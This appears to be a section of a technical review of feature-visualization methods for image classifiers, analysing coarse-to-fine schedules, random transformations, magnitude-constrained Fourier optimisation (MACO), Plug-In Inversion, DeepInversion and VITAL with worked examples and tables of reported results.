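| PPA | Scenes, buildings | 0.266 | 0.237 | Parallel straight lines |

The responses are in standardised units, with 0 as the average. The match with known brain regions is encouraging, particularly the streaks in the still image for MT, a motion area. MT's response rose so much partly because it started low, at −0.21 for random noise. In five of the seven cases, the target region had the highest predicted response. The exceptions were the image for V3, which raised V4 more (0.251), and the image for V2, which raised V1 slightly more (0.158). The paper's caption mentions only the V3 exception.

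Bladon and Bent tested the curriculum on the face area, FFA. They measured selectivity as the target region's response divided by the average response of the other regions. This ratio was 3.59 when optimisation started at full resolution and 13.33 when the resolution increased from 64 to 128 to 256. They attribute the gain, much as in the example above, to the layout settling before fine texture becomes available as an easier way to raise the response.

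The ratio exaggerates the difference because its denominator can be close to zero. If the face area's response was about 0.34 in both runs, the other regions averaged 0.095 in one and 0.026 in the other, which is a more modest improvement. The greyscale face image in the table was made without staging, yet its ratio is about 55 because its responses in the other six regions range from −0.147 to 0.189 and average only 0.006. For the PPA image, the ratio would be negative.

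When Bladon and Bent tried the three stages in greyscale, they found them "not obviously better" than staying at 64 × 64 for the whole run, and kept the simpler version. The baseline here never had the fine waves, whereas the baseline in the other comparison had them all from the start. Both results fit a simpler explanation than the benefit of establishing coarse structure before detail, which is that fine waves do harm here and adding them late does less harm than adding them early. The parameterisation they describe also has no frequency scale, so the schedule may have had an effect that a 1/f scale has in the standard recipe.

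Bladon and Bent also compared greyscale with colour on the 64 × 64 grid. The face area's response was almost the same, 0.339 in greyscale and 0.343 in colour, but the colour image had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. They attribute the tint and texture to the extra freedom of three colour channels instead of one, and consider the greyscale number a more faithful measure of the response to faces, a judgement based on how the images look. The texture isn't very fine in absolute terms, because waves on this grid are at least 8 pixels long along each axis.

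A photograph of a face, converted to greyscale, scored 0.080, so the optimised image scored about four times as high. A line drawing of a face scored 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The comparison uses only one photograph and one drawing, so the factor of four is rough. Bladon and Bent interpret the optimised image's higher score as a sign that the optimised images are partly adversarial. The highest-scoring face image was also not clearly the most face-like. In the published grid, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest one they had ever produced.

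A separate run subtracted only V4 and MT, the two regions that most often rose along with the face area, with a weight of 0.3. This lowered MT's response from 0.19 to 0.05 and V4's from 0.12 to 0.11, but the face area's response also fell, from 0.339 to 0.289.

### Little evidence from classifiers

Bladon and Bent list low-frequency curricula among the common components of feature visualization and cite Olah and colleagues (2017), but the recipe in that article, *Feature Visualization*, has no such schedule. It uses the same learning rate, parameterisation and set of random transformations at every step. Its history of the field does credit Mordvintsev and colleagues (2015) with multi-scale optimisation. The article's images show that GoogLeNet visualizations can be clear without a curriculum when the other components are used.

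There are very few controlled tests on classifiers. Øygard's posts show pictures without a version made at constant blur for comparison, and *Drawing with GoogLeNet* notes that its pictures are the best of several attempts. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, the weakening blur gave recognisable dogs, birds and coastlines for VGG-S, a network with five convolutional layers. It worked less well on GoogLeNet and the deeper VGG-16. The GoogLeNet images had more detail but looked unreal, with a plausible pattern in the centre and random detail towards the edges. Øygard tentatively suggests that every layer discards information such as pose and lighting, and that running the network backwards means guessing this information again, with no coordination between layers. If so, settling the coarse structure early doesn't solve the problem, because the guesses also concern structure.

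In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build the image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, all enlarged to full size. They optimise all the components at once rather than from coarse to fine, so the method isn't a curriculum. The targets are CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions.

The sum works as a preconditioner. Suppose enlarging a component copies each of its values over a square block. A value in the 7 × 7 component then controls 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. If all of those pixels have the same gradient g, the value's gradient is 1,024g, and a plain gradient step moves the whole block 1,024 times as much as the finest component does. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, the contributions to the coarse value cancel and only the finest component moves. Fort and Whitaker used plain stochastic gradient descent, which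 preserves this advantage, whereas Adam would remove part of it. The method can still produce any image, because the finest component can do so on its own.

Their ablation consists of three pictures. Optimising pixels directly gave noise, adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the multi-resolution sum as well gave a coherent image. They state that neither the sum nor the random changes are enough alone. They report no measurements across many images, and say that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The result is weak evidence against needing a schedule, since coarse and fine components developed together and the images were coherent after only 100 steps. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reuses the method with components from 8 × 8 upwards, again optimising them all together.

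### What coarse-first search can miss

A coarse-first search chooses a layout by its activation without detail, so it can miss one that would give a higher activation with detail. Suppose layout A gives an activation of 5 without detail and 6 with it, while layout B gives 3 without detail and 10 with it. The search favours A in the coarse stage. If every path from A to B passes through lower activations, gradient ascent stays at A after detail is added and ends at 6. Using several random starts helps only if some of them lead to B during the coarse stage.

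The risk is greatest for units that respond to fine texture. A blurred image may leave such a unit at zero, with no gradient to follow, or the unit may respond weakly to coarse shapes that have little to do with what it detects. Øygard ran into the zero-gradient problem when starting from a blank image, and replaced the network's rectifiers with "leaky" ones, which pass a small part of a negative input. This restores a gradient, but it may still be a poor guide to the right layout.

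Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that their decaying gradient blur improved some Stable Diffusion visualizations and worsened others. They compared no blur with three starting strengths on six ordinary channels and six features from a sparse autoencoder. A light blur gave the best image for most of the ordinary channels, with sharper shapes and more contrast. No blur was best for four of the autoencoder features, and blur made no difference for the other two. One of the four showed diagonal, cable-like lines that any amount of blurring softened. They judged the results by eye. Each run started from an image that the model had generated with the feature turned up, so a rough layout already existed and the test gives little evidence of how well a schedule finds one.

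Lifting a restriction can be better than keeping it, as with one of their ordinary channels, whose images had a fine, feather-like texture. A permanent total-variation penalty smoothed this texture away at every strength they tried, but the decaying blur did not. In one of the two test conditions, a light blur gave the best result.

Once the schedule lifts the restriction on high frequencies, nothing in it stops them from filling the image with noise again. DeepDream runs only 10 steps at full size, and Øygard's notebook runs only 10 at its narrowest blur, so some of the smoothness of their images probably comes from stopping early.

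## Transformation robustness and the complete procedure

Transformation robustness counters noise until the last step, whereas a weakening blur or a widening mask stops doing so just when fine detail becomes available. Before each gradient step, the program shifts, scales and rotates the image by small random amounts, then optimises the unit's response to the altered copy. A pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place therefore gains little. Olah and colleagues credit Mordvintsev and colleagues (2015) with introducing the random shifts, known as jitter, and report that even small alterations seem very effective, especially when combined with a method that limits high frequencies.

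### Averaging over altered copies

Write τ for a random alteration and τ(x) for the altered image. The objective changes from a(x) to

E_τ[a(τ(x))]

which is the average activation over all the alterations that the program might draw. This makes the method a regulariser, because it changes which image scores best.

The 2017 recipe allows more than 17 million combinations of shifts, scales and angles, far too many to average at every step. Fortunately, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

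∇E_τ[a(τ(x))] = E_τ[∇a(τ(x))]

A single random τ therefore gives a gradient that is right on average, though any one draw may be well off. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the procedure with one new τ per step. Adam smooths the gradients by averaging them over roughly the last ten steps at its usual settings. *What do Vision Transformers Learn* (2022) reduces the randomness further by using a batch of eight altered copies per step.

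Data augmentation uses the same operations in training to change the weights until the network gives the same answer to altered copies of the photographs. Feature visualization changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, so it can't make a network less sensitive to shifts. It can only find images to which the network already responds steadily.

### What jitter does to a wave

Take a unit whose response is linear in the pixels, a(x) = w·x, and a single row of pixels. Shifting the row by d pixels turns the wave exp(2πi·fn) into exp(2πi·f(n − d)), which is the same wave multiplied by exp(−2πi·fd). If every whole-pixel shift from −J to J is equally likely, the average multiplier is a geometric series:

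(1/(2J+1)) Σ_d exp(−2πi·fd) = sin(πf(2J+1)) / ((2J+1) sin(πf))

The unit's average response to the wave is its ordinary response times this factor:

| Wave | J = 1 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates from pixel to pixel | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| Repeats every 4 pixels | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Repeats every 32 pixels | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Repeats every 224 pixels | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first entry is negative because two of the three shifts reverse the signs of the alternating pattern. For this linear unit, jitter is equivalent to blurring the gradient with a flat window 2J + 1 pixels wide.

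Olah and colleagues got images full of detail with a jitter of 16 pixels, although according to the last column it should remove everything except the broadest shapes. Most of their images target a whole channel, and the rectifier makes the channel's neurons nonlinear.

The neurons of a channel sit one stride apart. When the image moves by one stride, each neuron receives what its neighbour received, and the channel's average changes only at the borders. A pattern's position therefore affects the average mainly through where the pattern falls between neighbouring neurons. In GoogLeNet's mixed4a, a grid of 14 × 14 neurons covers 224 × 224 pixels, so the combined stride is 16 pixels. Shifts of 5 and 21 pixels differ by one stride and have nearly the same effect.

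The checkerboards in the gradient come from this grid. In the earlier example of a filter with stride 2, the gradient along the row was 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 whatever the image contained. With a jitter of one pixel, the average gradient is 1.33, 1.67, 1.33, 1.67, 1.33, so the alternation is a third as strong and has the opposite sign, as the formula predicts. A jitter of up to 16 pixels either way covers the 16 possible offsets in mixed4a almost evenly, so it nearly cancels any pattern that comes only from the grid.

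When a shift moves a stripe that the channel really detects, the gradient strengthens the stripe in its new place. Backpropagating through the shift applies that gradient to the same stripe in the original image, so contributions from different steps add up instead of cancelling as the grid's do.

A vision transformer has a similar grid, formed by the borders between its patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn* uses a jitter of up to 32 pixels in each direction, enough to cover every offset even for patches 32 pixels wide.

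### Scaling, rotation, borders and noise

Jitter moves every pixel by the same amount. Scaling and rotation move pixels further the further they are from the centre:

| Distance from the centre | Scaling by 5% | Rotation by 5° |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 1 pixel | 1.7 pixels |
| 112 pixels, the edge of a 224-pixel image | 5.6 pixels | 9.8 pixels |

One pixel is a quarter of a cycle for a wave that repeats every 4 pixels. A large patch of fine texture can't stay aligned with a network's filters through such changes, but a broad shape stays nearly aligned. Both operations also place pixels between the points of the original grid, so the program must interpolate. Linear interpolation halfway between two pixels gives their average, which completely erases a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

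Any shift also leaves an empty strip at one border. The usual remedy is to pad the image first and crop it afterwards. Fort and Whitaker avoid padding by optimising a larger image, wider and taller by twice the maximum shift, and sending the network a random window of it. The finished picture is the central crop.

Added pixel noise works by a different mechanism. For a linear unit it does nothing on average, because E[w·(x + n)] = w·x when the noise n has mean zero. Its effect depends on the curvature of the activation. Suppose the activation along some direction in image space is a peak of height 1 and width w, exp(−u²/2w²). Noise with standard deviation σ lowers the average at the top to

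w / √(w² + σ²)

With σ = 0.1, a peak of width 0.02 falls to 0.20, while one of width 0.5 falls only to 0.98. Noise therefore favours images that still score well when many pixels change slightly, and adversarial patterns often don't. *What do Vision Transformers Learn* starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and reduces it steadily to 0 over 400 steps, so only broad peaks influence the optimisation at first. This resembles a low-frequency curriculum, but it restricts the shape of the peaks rather than the frequencies.

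### The 2017 procedure in full

The pseudocode below combines the settings that *Feature Visualization* lists with the image-building rule from the Lucid code. F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, s is the 1/f scale, and M is the colour matrix, already divided by the length of its longest column.

```
z ← random Fourier coefficients, standard deviation 0.01

repeat 2,560 times:
    # optional curriculum: replace s by m_t ⊙ s, where the
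    # mask m_t admits higher frequencies as t increases
    v ← F⁻¹(s ⊙ z) / 4           three planes of waves
    x ← sigmoid(M v)             mix colours, keep pixels in 0–1

    y ← pad x by 16 pixels on each side
    y ← shift y at random by up to 16 pixels
    y ← scale y by one of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025, 1.05
    y ← rotate y by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5
    y ← shift y at random by up to 8 pixels
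    y ← crop the padding

    a ← activation of the chosen unit on y
    g ← gradient of a with respect to z
    z ← Adam step that raises a, step size 0.05

rebuild x from z and show it without the random changes
```

The gradient passes backward through the crop, the shifts, the rotation and the scaling before it reaches the pixels, the colours and then the coefficients. Each transformation is differentiable in the pixel values. The random draws are constant within an optimisation step, so the program doesn't need to differentiate with respect to them.

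The article doesn't explain why there are two shifts. The first changes which part of the image lies at the centre of the rotation, where nothing moves, and the second changes where the rotated image falls on the network's grid. For a linear unit, the attenuation factors of the two shifts multiply, so a pattern that alternates pixel by pixel keeps 1/33 × 1/17, or about 0.2%, of its strength.

The sequence of transformations has changed little since. *SALVE* pads a ResNet-18 input with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by 8 pixels, scales and rotates it, and crops the centre back to 224 × 224. It optimises pixels instead of Fourier coefficients.

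### Removing the alterations from the Fourier recipe

*Feature Visualization* uses pictures as evidence for combining preconditioning with random transformations. Measurements came later, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), where Fel and colleagues maximised class logits of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. They tested the Fourier procedure with and without its random transformations.

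One of their measures was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Santurkar and colleagues used to compare their images with BigGAN's. To compute it, a program runs the made images and a set of photographs through Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and records the activations of a late layer for every image. It summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix C of those activations, and computes

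FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single activation, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Two sets with the same statistics have an FID of 0. The second measure, plausibility, is the distance from a visualization to the nearest photographs of its class in the activations of the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better for both.

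| Fourier recipe on FlexiViT | With transformations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.22 | 12.4 |
| FID | 259.0 | 312.5 |
| Plausibility distance | 673.3 | 735.9 |

Without the transformations, the logit was almost four times as high, but the images were further from photographs on both measures. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between optimisation quality and realism. The higher logit is to be expected, because without transformations every step could go towards raising the logit for one exact arrangement of pixels.

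An FID of 259 is very far from that of photographs, so the transformations made the images less unnatural but not realistic. The scores come from 500 images, a small sample for estimating a large covariance matrix. The same recipe on the same network has an FID of 250.25 in the paper's main comparison, which suggests that differences of about ten mean little, but the change here was 53.5. The test removed all the transformations at once, so it doesn't show which of them lowered the FID. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats these figures.

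Fel and colleagues also describe it as common knowledge that deeper networks need more and larger transformations. They report that no number of transformations was enough on modern architectures. Their own method, MACO, keeps only random crops and added noise.

### Plug-In Inversion

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, went further and tried to replace penalties with random alterations altogether. Penalties need a separate strength for each network, and they wanted one set of settings that would work for any classifier. Their method makes images of classes and combines five components:

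- **Jitter**, as above.
- **ColorShift**, which changes each colour channel from x to σx − μ. The program draws μ between −1 and 1, and σ between 0.37 and 2.72.
- **Ensembling**, which averages the error over up to 32 colour-shifted copies at each step.
- **Zoom**, which starts with a small image and enlarges it in stages.
- **Centering**, which optimises a patch in the middle and adds a border of random noise at each stage.

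For a 224-pixel image, the run starts from 28 × 28 pixels of noise. The first stage enlarges this to 42 pixels and pads it to 56, and the seventh enlarges a 196-pixel image to 210 and pads it to 224. Each stage runs for 400 steps and restarts Adam. Zoom and centering thus create a coarse-to-fine schedule, like those in the previous section, that also starts from the middle of the image.

ColorShift looks like the opposite of decorrelated colour, since it forces the image into colours that photographs don't have. For a linear unit, it would only rescale the average response, without favouring coarse patterns. Its effect on a deep network must come from nonlinearity, because the pattern has to work at many contrasts and in many tints. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this forces the search to find meaningful shapes instead of scoring well with natural-looking colour and texture alone.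 In their pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a weak total variation penalty gave noise and a strong one gave blur. With ColorShift, the penalty's strength hardly mattered, and they could drop the penalty entirely.

They also compared ColorShift with random flips, crops, ordinary colour changes and conversion to greyscale, on both a robust and an ordinary ResNet-50. ColorShift gave the best images, judged by eye.

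For a numerical test they made one image per ImageNet class and asked a range of other classifiers to label it. The baseline was a DeepDream-style method with total variation and an L2 penalty:

| Network behind the images | Measure | Plug-In Inversion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 (transformer) | Correct label | 77.0% | 35.2% |
| | Inception Score | 28.17 | 2.72 |
| ResMLP 36 (no convolution or attention) | Correct label | 49.2% | 51.3% |
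| | Inception Score | 6.79 | 3.27 |

The gain on the transformer is large, and most of the labels came from networks that weren't used to make the images, so the patterns were more than quirks of one network's weights. On ResMLP the accuracy was about equal. The comparison tests the complete procedure, including the staged schedule, so it doesn't show how much the random transformations contribute on their own. A drawback of the procedure is that the colours are plainly unnatural.

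### Which alterations matter

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried four strengths of transformation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising jitter, rotation and scaling together:

| Level | Jitter | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

The jitter is measured in cells of the compressed latent image. Each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels of the picture, so even level 1 shifts the picture by about 8 pixels. For ordinary channels, level 1 was usually best. Level 0 left dense, repeating fine patterns, and the two stronger levels washed out the structure. In one channel, level 1 produced hills and trees, while level 3 produced only abstract colour.

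No single setting worked best for all six sparse-autoencoder features. Strong transformations changed the visualisation of one feature from a muddy, crowd-like texture to clear cables, which also appeared in the dataset images that activated the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the transformations helped the search escape from an uninterpretable local maximum. Two penalties on the latent values produced the same change, so it didn't require transformations.

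Fort and Whitaker needed random shifts and pixel noise to get coherent images from CLIP models, and wrote that more complex alterations might improve quality further. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* adopted their method because images made without it transferred poorly. The paper introduced the alterations together with the multi-resolution image, so either could explain the improvement. None of this work since 2025 measures the effects of jitter, rotation and scaling separately on an image classifier.

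### What the averaging hides

A unit may care about exactly the properties that the program randomises. Consider a unit that detects lines at one angle, and suppose its response to a line θ degrees away from that angle is exp(−θ²/450), a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. This table gives the average response under different ranges of random rotation:

| Random rotation | Line at the preferred angle | Line 20° off |
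|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Up to 5° either way | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Any angle | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the 2017 setting, the correct line still scores more than twice as high as the wrong one, so the image should show the correct angle. At 45 degrees the two scores are nearly equal, and the starting noise could decide the angle. The finished image might then make a quite selective unit look like a general line detector. A unit tuned to within two or three degrees would lose some precision even at the 2017 setting.

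Real units fit this pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi's algorithm includes random transformations, and their images of MobileNet's early channels still show edges at definite angles. One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's autoencoder features consistently produced strokes from top left to bottom right when the image was rotated by up to 5 degrees. Another, which showed diagonal green strokes, looked best at level 0 or 1. This agrees with the calculation, but jitter and scaling also increased at the higher levels.

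Scale is similar. Each block in ResNet-18 adds its input to its output. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for channels where the input and output carry the same pattern at different sizes. In one block, 46 channels, or about 18%, met the criteria. One criterion was that doubling the size of the pattern preferred by the block's input raised the response of the block's own output. Random scaling by 5% leaves a twofold difference easy to see, whereas scaling by a factor of up to 1.8 would span most of that difference.

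Changes in position cause more trouble, at least for single neurons. Longon optimised the central neuron of each channel and found that strong jitter did not reliably produce a high activation. The linear calculation explains why. A single-neuron objective includes no neighbouring neurons that could respond to the pattern when it moves, so a jitter of 16 pixels averages the neuron's filter over 33 positions along each axis. An early neuron responds to only a small patch of the image, and jitter may move the pattern out of that patch entirely. Longon therefore used no jitter in the early blocks, 4 pixels in some middle layers and the standard 16 in the deeper ones, giving up some interpretability for more accurate activations.

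Random transformations can also encourage repetition. Suppose the network receives a random crop half as wide and half as high as the image, and the image contains one object in the centre that takes up a quarter of its width and height. The crop contains the whole object only a quarter of the time. Extra copies elsewhere make each crop more likely to contain one, so they raise the average activation. The small shifts in the 2017 recipe encourage repetition much less than large crops do.

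Repetition has other causes too. Zhu and Cangelosi got clusters of ladybugs and butterflies when they maximised class logits in MobileNet, and attributed them to the network's reliance on local features. MobileNet also averages its last grid of activations over all positions before computing the class scores, which favours repetition just as the channel objective does. A picture full of ladybugs therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned to associate ladybugs with groups.

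## Newer networks: fixed magnitudes, matched statistics and learned priors

On newer networks, the frequency scale and random transformations no longer control fine detail. Fel and colleagues measured the problem in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the Fourier recipe to maximise each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class logits, made ten images per class, and averaged their Fourier magnitudes. The images had more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. This excess did not appear with older networks such as VGG or LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits.

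They suspect that the frequency scale stops working when a network is too deep. This is plausible, because the scale only slows the growth of fine waves. But a vision transformer also differs from VGG in how it divides up the image, so depth may not be the cause. The comparison is two plots without numbers, so the size of the excess is hard to state.

Later methods rely more directly on real photographs. Some use only the average spectrum of photographs, others use the activations that photographs produce, and others use an image generator trained on photographs. As with stronger penalties, more realistic images make it harder to tell what came from the classifier.

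### Fixing the magnitudes and searching over phase

MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, is short for magnitude-constrained optimisation. It writes each Fourier coefficient as a magnitude r and a phase φ, sets r to the average magnitude of that wave across ImageNet photographs, and optimises only φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with φ chosen to maximise E_τ[a(τ(x))]

The row of pixels 7, 3, 3, 3 from earlier has magnitudes 16, 4, 4 and 4. Turning the phase of the one-cycle wave by 90 degrees changes the row to 5, 1, 5, 5. The row now has one dark pixel instead of one bright one, but the squared deviations from the mean still add up to 12. The magnitudes fix the overall contrast of any image in the same way, so the optimiser can't increase the contrast to raise the activation. MACO needs no penalty strength or frequency scale, and the optimiser adjusts half as many numbers because the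 magnitudes are fixed.

A linear unit, a(x) = w·x, shows how the network and the photographs share the work. If the filter w has Fourier magnitudes |W_k| and phases θ_k, the activation on an image of N pixels is

a = (1/N) Σ_k |W_k| r_k cos(φ_k − θ_k)

This is largest when every φ_k equals θ_k, so the best image has the filter's phases and an average photograph's magnitudes. Where |W_k| is 0, the filter doesn't respond to that frequency, but the wave still appears at full strength in its starting phase. The finished image can therefore contain a good deal that the unit doesn't respond to.

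Fel and colleagues use a transparency mask to hide irrelevant content. They average the pixel gradients over the whole run and fade out the places where the gradients were small. MACO's random crops cover about a quarter of the image on average, and its added noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A run has 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a step size of 1.0, which is about 57 degrees for a phase.

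### How much the fixed magnitudes contribute

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with pixel optimisation, giving each of the other two methods the same ten transformations. They used the plausibility distance and FID described in the previous section, and a transfer score, which is the share of images that other classifiers label correctly. The transfer scores here are averages over six classifiers:

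| Network | Measure | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility distance | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| | FID | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| | Transfer | 81% | 40% | not given |
| ViT | Plausibility distance | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| | FID | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| | Transfer | 64% | 40% | not given |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility distance | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| | FID | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |
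| | Transfer | 91% | 38% | not given |

The transfer scores are the most convincing because they come from networks that weren't used to make the images. The FID gains are small. MACO's FID on FlexiViT is 211.0 in the paper's ablation but 230.7 in this table, a difference as large as its improvement over the Fourier recipe here.

The ablation removes one component after another. Its plausibility distances are on a different scale from those above:

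| MACO on FlexiViT | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |

The last row keeps only the fixed magnitudes. Its scores are close to those of the Fourier recipe without its transformations, which had a plausibility distance of 735.9 and an FID of 312.5. The fixed magnitudes alone therefore made little difference to these scores. Most of the improvement in FID came from the crops. The ablation doesn't test whether free magnitudes would do as well with MACO's crops and noise.

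Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, provide that test as part of evaluating a different method. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, their Fourier baseline had the same settings as MACO, except that the magnitudes were free. They made three images of every ImageNet class for each of five networks. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for free magnitudes and the second for fixed ones:

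| Network | Network gives the intended label | FID, ResNet-50's features | FID, the network's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3%, 29.4% | 422, 361 | 422, 361 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1%, 66.1% | 454, 370 | 59.6, 62.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5%, 9.2% | 410, 419 | 1.63, 1.80 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3%, 44.3% | 448, 372 | 991, 947 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0%, 24.9% | 332, 281 | 1,983, 2,319 |

Fixing the magnitudes raised the share of correct labels on four of the five networks. It also improved FID on four of the five when FID was computed with ResNet-50 features, but on only two when it was computed with each network's own features. The comparison may be somewhat biased against free magnitudes, because a step size of 1.0 suits angles but may be too large for ordinary coefficients.

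The two papers also report very different recognition rates for MACO's images. Other classifiers recognised 91% of the images Fel and colleagues made from ResNetV2, whereas ResNet-50 recognised only 29.4% of the images Görgün and colleagues made from ResNet-50 itself. The papers used different networks and different image sizes, 512 pixels in the first and 224 in the second. When Görgün and colleagues increased the size to 1,024 pixels, they found the images easier to read, but ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%.

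### Does phase carry the content?

MACO relies on the idea that people recognise objects mainly by phase. In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the Fourier magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, and the result looked like the one that supplied the phases. However, Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues (2004), whom Fel and colleagues cite, describe rapid scene categorisation in their title as "an amplitude-based process".

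Classifiers might also differ from people. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, tested this by repeating the 1981 experiment inside four trained classifiers. For two images A and B of different classes, the program stops at a chosen layer and builds a mixed activation:

h = |h_A| · phase(h_B)

It then completes the forward pass and records whether the network predicts A's class or B's. The phase of a complex number is an angle, but the phase of an ordinary activation is its sign, so if the activation is 2.5 for A and −0.4 for B, the mixture is −2.5.

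Across 2,488 pairs of images from 100 classes, the prediction matched the image that supplied the phase or sign in 91% of cases for the last block of a vision transformer and 88% for ResNet-50, compared with 1% by chance. The rate was 76% for PRISM2D and 75% for GFNet, two networks that use Fourier transforms internally. In ResNet-50, the swap worked only before the rectifier, because every value after it is positive or zero and there are no opposite signs to exchange.

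This is weaker support for MACO than it may seem, because the sign of a hidden activation isn't the phase of a wave in an image. The swap on raw pixels, which Yıldırım ran for comparison, is the closest experiment to MACO's premise, and it moved only about 14% of predictions to the phase donor. Yıldırım concludes that networks build their phase code internally and don't inherit it from the pixels. The early layers of ResNet-50 offer better support, since swapping the Fourier phases of the activation grids there moved about 70% of predictions.

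MACO also uses average magnitudes rather than those of another image. Yıldırım tried average magnitudes in the hidden layers. Accuracy barely changed in three of the networks but fell almost to chance in ResNet-50, where the magnitudes carry the information after each rectifier. A direct test of MACO's premise would be to replace the magnitudes of photographs with the ImageNet average, keep their phases, and measure how much accuracy a classifier loses.

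Even if phase identifies most objects, some units may need an unusual spectrum. An image covered in fine stripes has nearly all its energy in a few waves. MACO can't produce one because it keeps every wave at its average strength. It can form a small patch of stripes, since many waves can line up in one place, but the remaining energy must appear as something else. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on, including spurious features, may require an unnatural spectrum. Such an image could be more informative but score worse on their measures.

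### Statistics stored in the network

An image with a natural spectrum can still produce activations that no photograph would. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov et al., 2019) constrains the activations instead. Its method, DeepInversion, uses a trained network to generate substitute training images when the original photographs are too sensitive or too numerous to share.

The method relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in most convolutional networks of the time. During training, this layer rescales each channel by the channel's current mean and variance, and stores running averages of both. The finished network therefore contains a rough summary of its training photographs. DeepInversion penalises departures from it:

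R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances in layer l for a batch of generated images, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. The full objective adds the classification error, total variation and an L2 penalty.

Yin and colleagues tested the images by training a new network, a ResNet-18, on them. The original ResNet-34 classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The new network reached 13.6% when trained on unregularised images and 30.0% on images made with total variation and the L2 penalty. Matching the stored statistics raised this to 91.4%. The generated images evidently contained most of what the new network needed, though this doesn't establish that any single image shows what a unit detects.

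The stored values describe the whole training set, so they are a poor target for one image. A photograph of a candle may not have the same average activations as ImageNet. Görgün and colleagues found that generating images one at a time instead of in batches of 64 gave worse results on ResNet-50. The FID rose from 35.8 to 123.8, and the share of images to which a CLIP model assigned the intended label fell from 29.9% to 4.7%. The method also doesn't work on standard vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation.

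### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Two channels can have the same mean and variance but behave differently. For example, the activations 4, 4, 0, 0 and 5.46, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 both have a mean of about 2 and a variance of about 4, but the first channel responds strongly in two of the four positions and the second in only one. Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to match the whole distribution of values.

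To visualize a class, VITAL runs 50 random training photographs of that class through the network. In each channel of several layers, it sorts every photograph's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists. The generated image's activations then have to match these averages, in any arrangement.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged list is 0, 0, 2, 8. If the image's activations are 3, 9, 1, 5, the highest gets the target 8, the second highest gets 2, and the others get 0. The loss is the mean squared difference:

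[(3 − 0)² + (9 − 8)² + (1 − 0)² + (5 − 2)²] / 4 = 5

An image with an activation of 8 at all four positions would have a loss of 41. A pattern that repeats across the image therefore has a high loss, unless it also repeats in the photographs. At each step, the program assigns new targets and uses the gradient of the loss to update the pixels. It also shifts the image at random, and the full loss includes weak total variation and L2 penalties.

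For a unit inside the network, the reference images are the 50 patches, from different photographs, that activate it most. Matching all their activations would also reproduce their backgrounds, so VITAL first multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the unit's output and divides it among earlier activations according to their contributions. For example, in the patches for an ear detector, one channel might respond to ears with an activation of 4 and another to grass with an activation of 5. If their relevances are 0.9 and 0, the values to match are 3.6 and 0, and the image can match them without containing grass.

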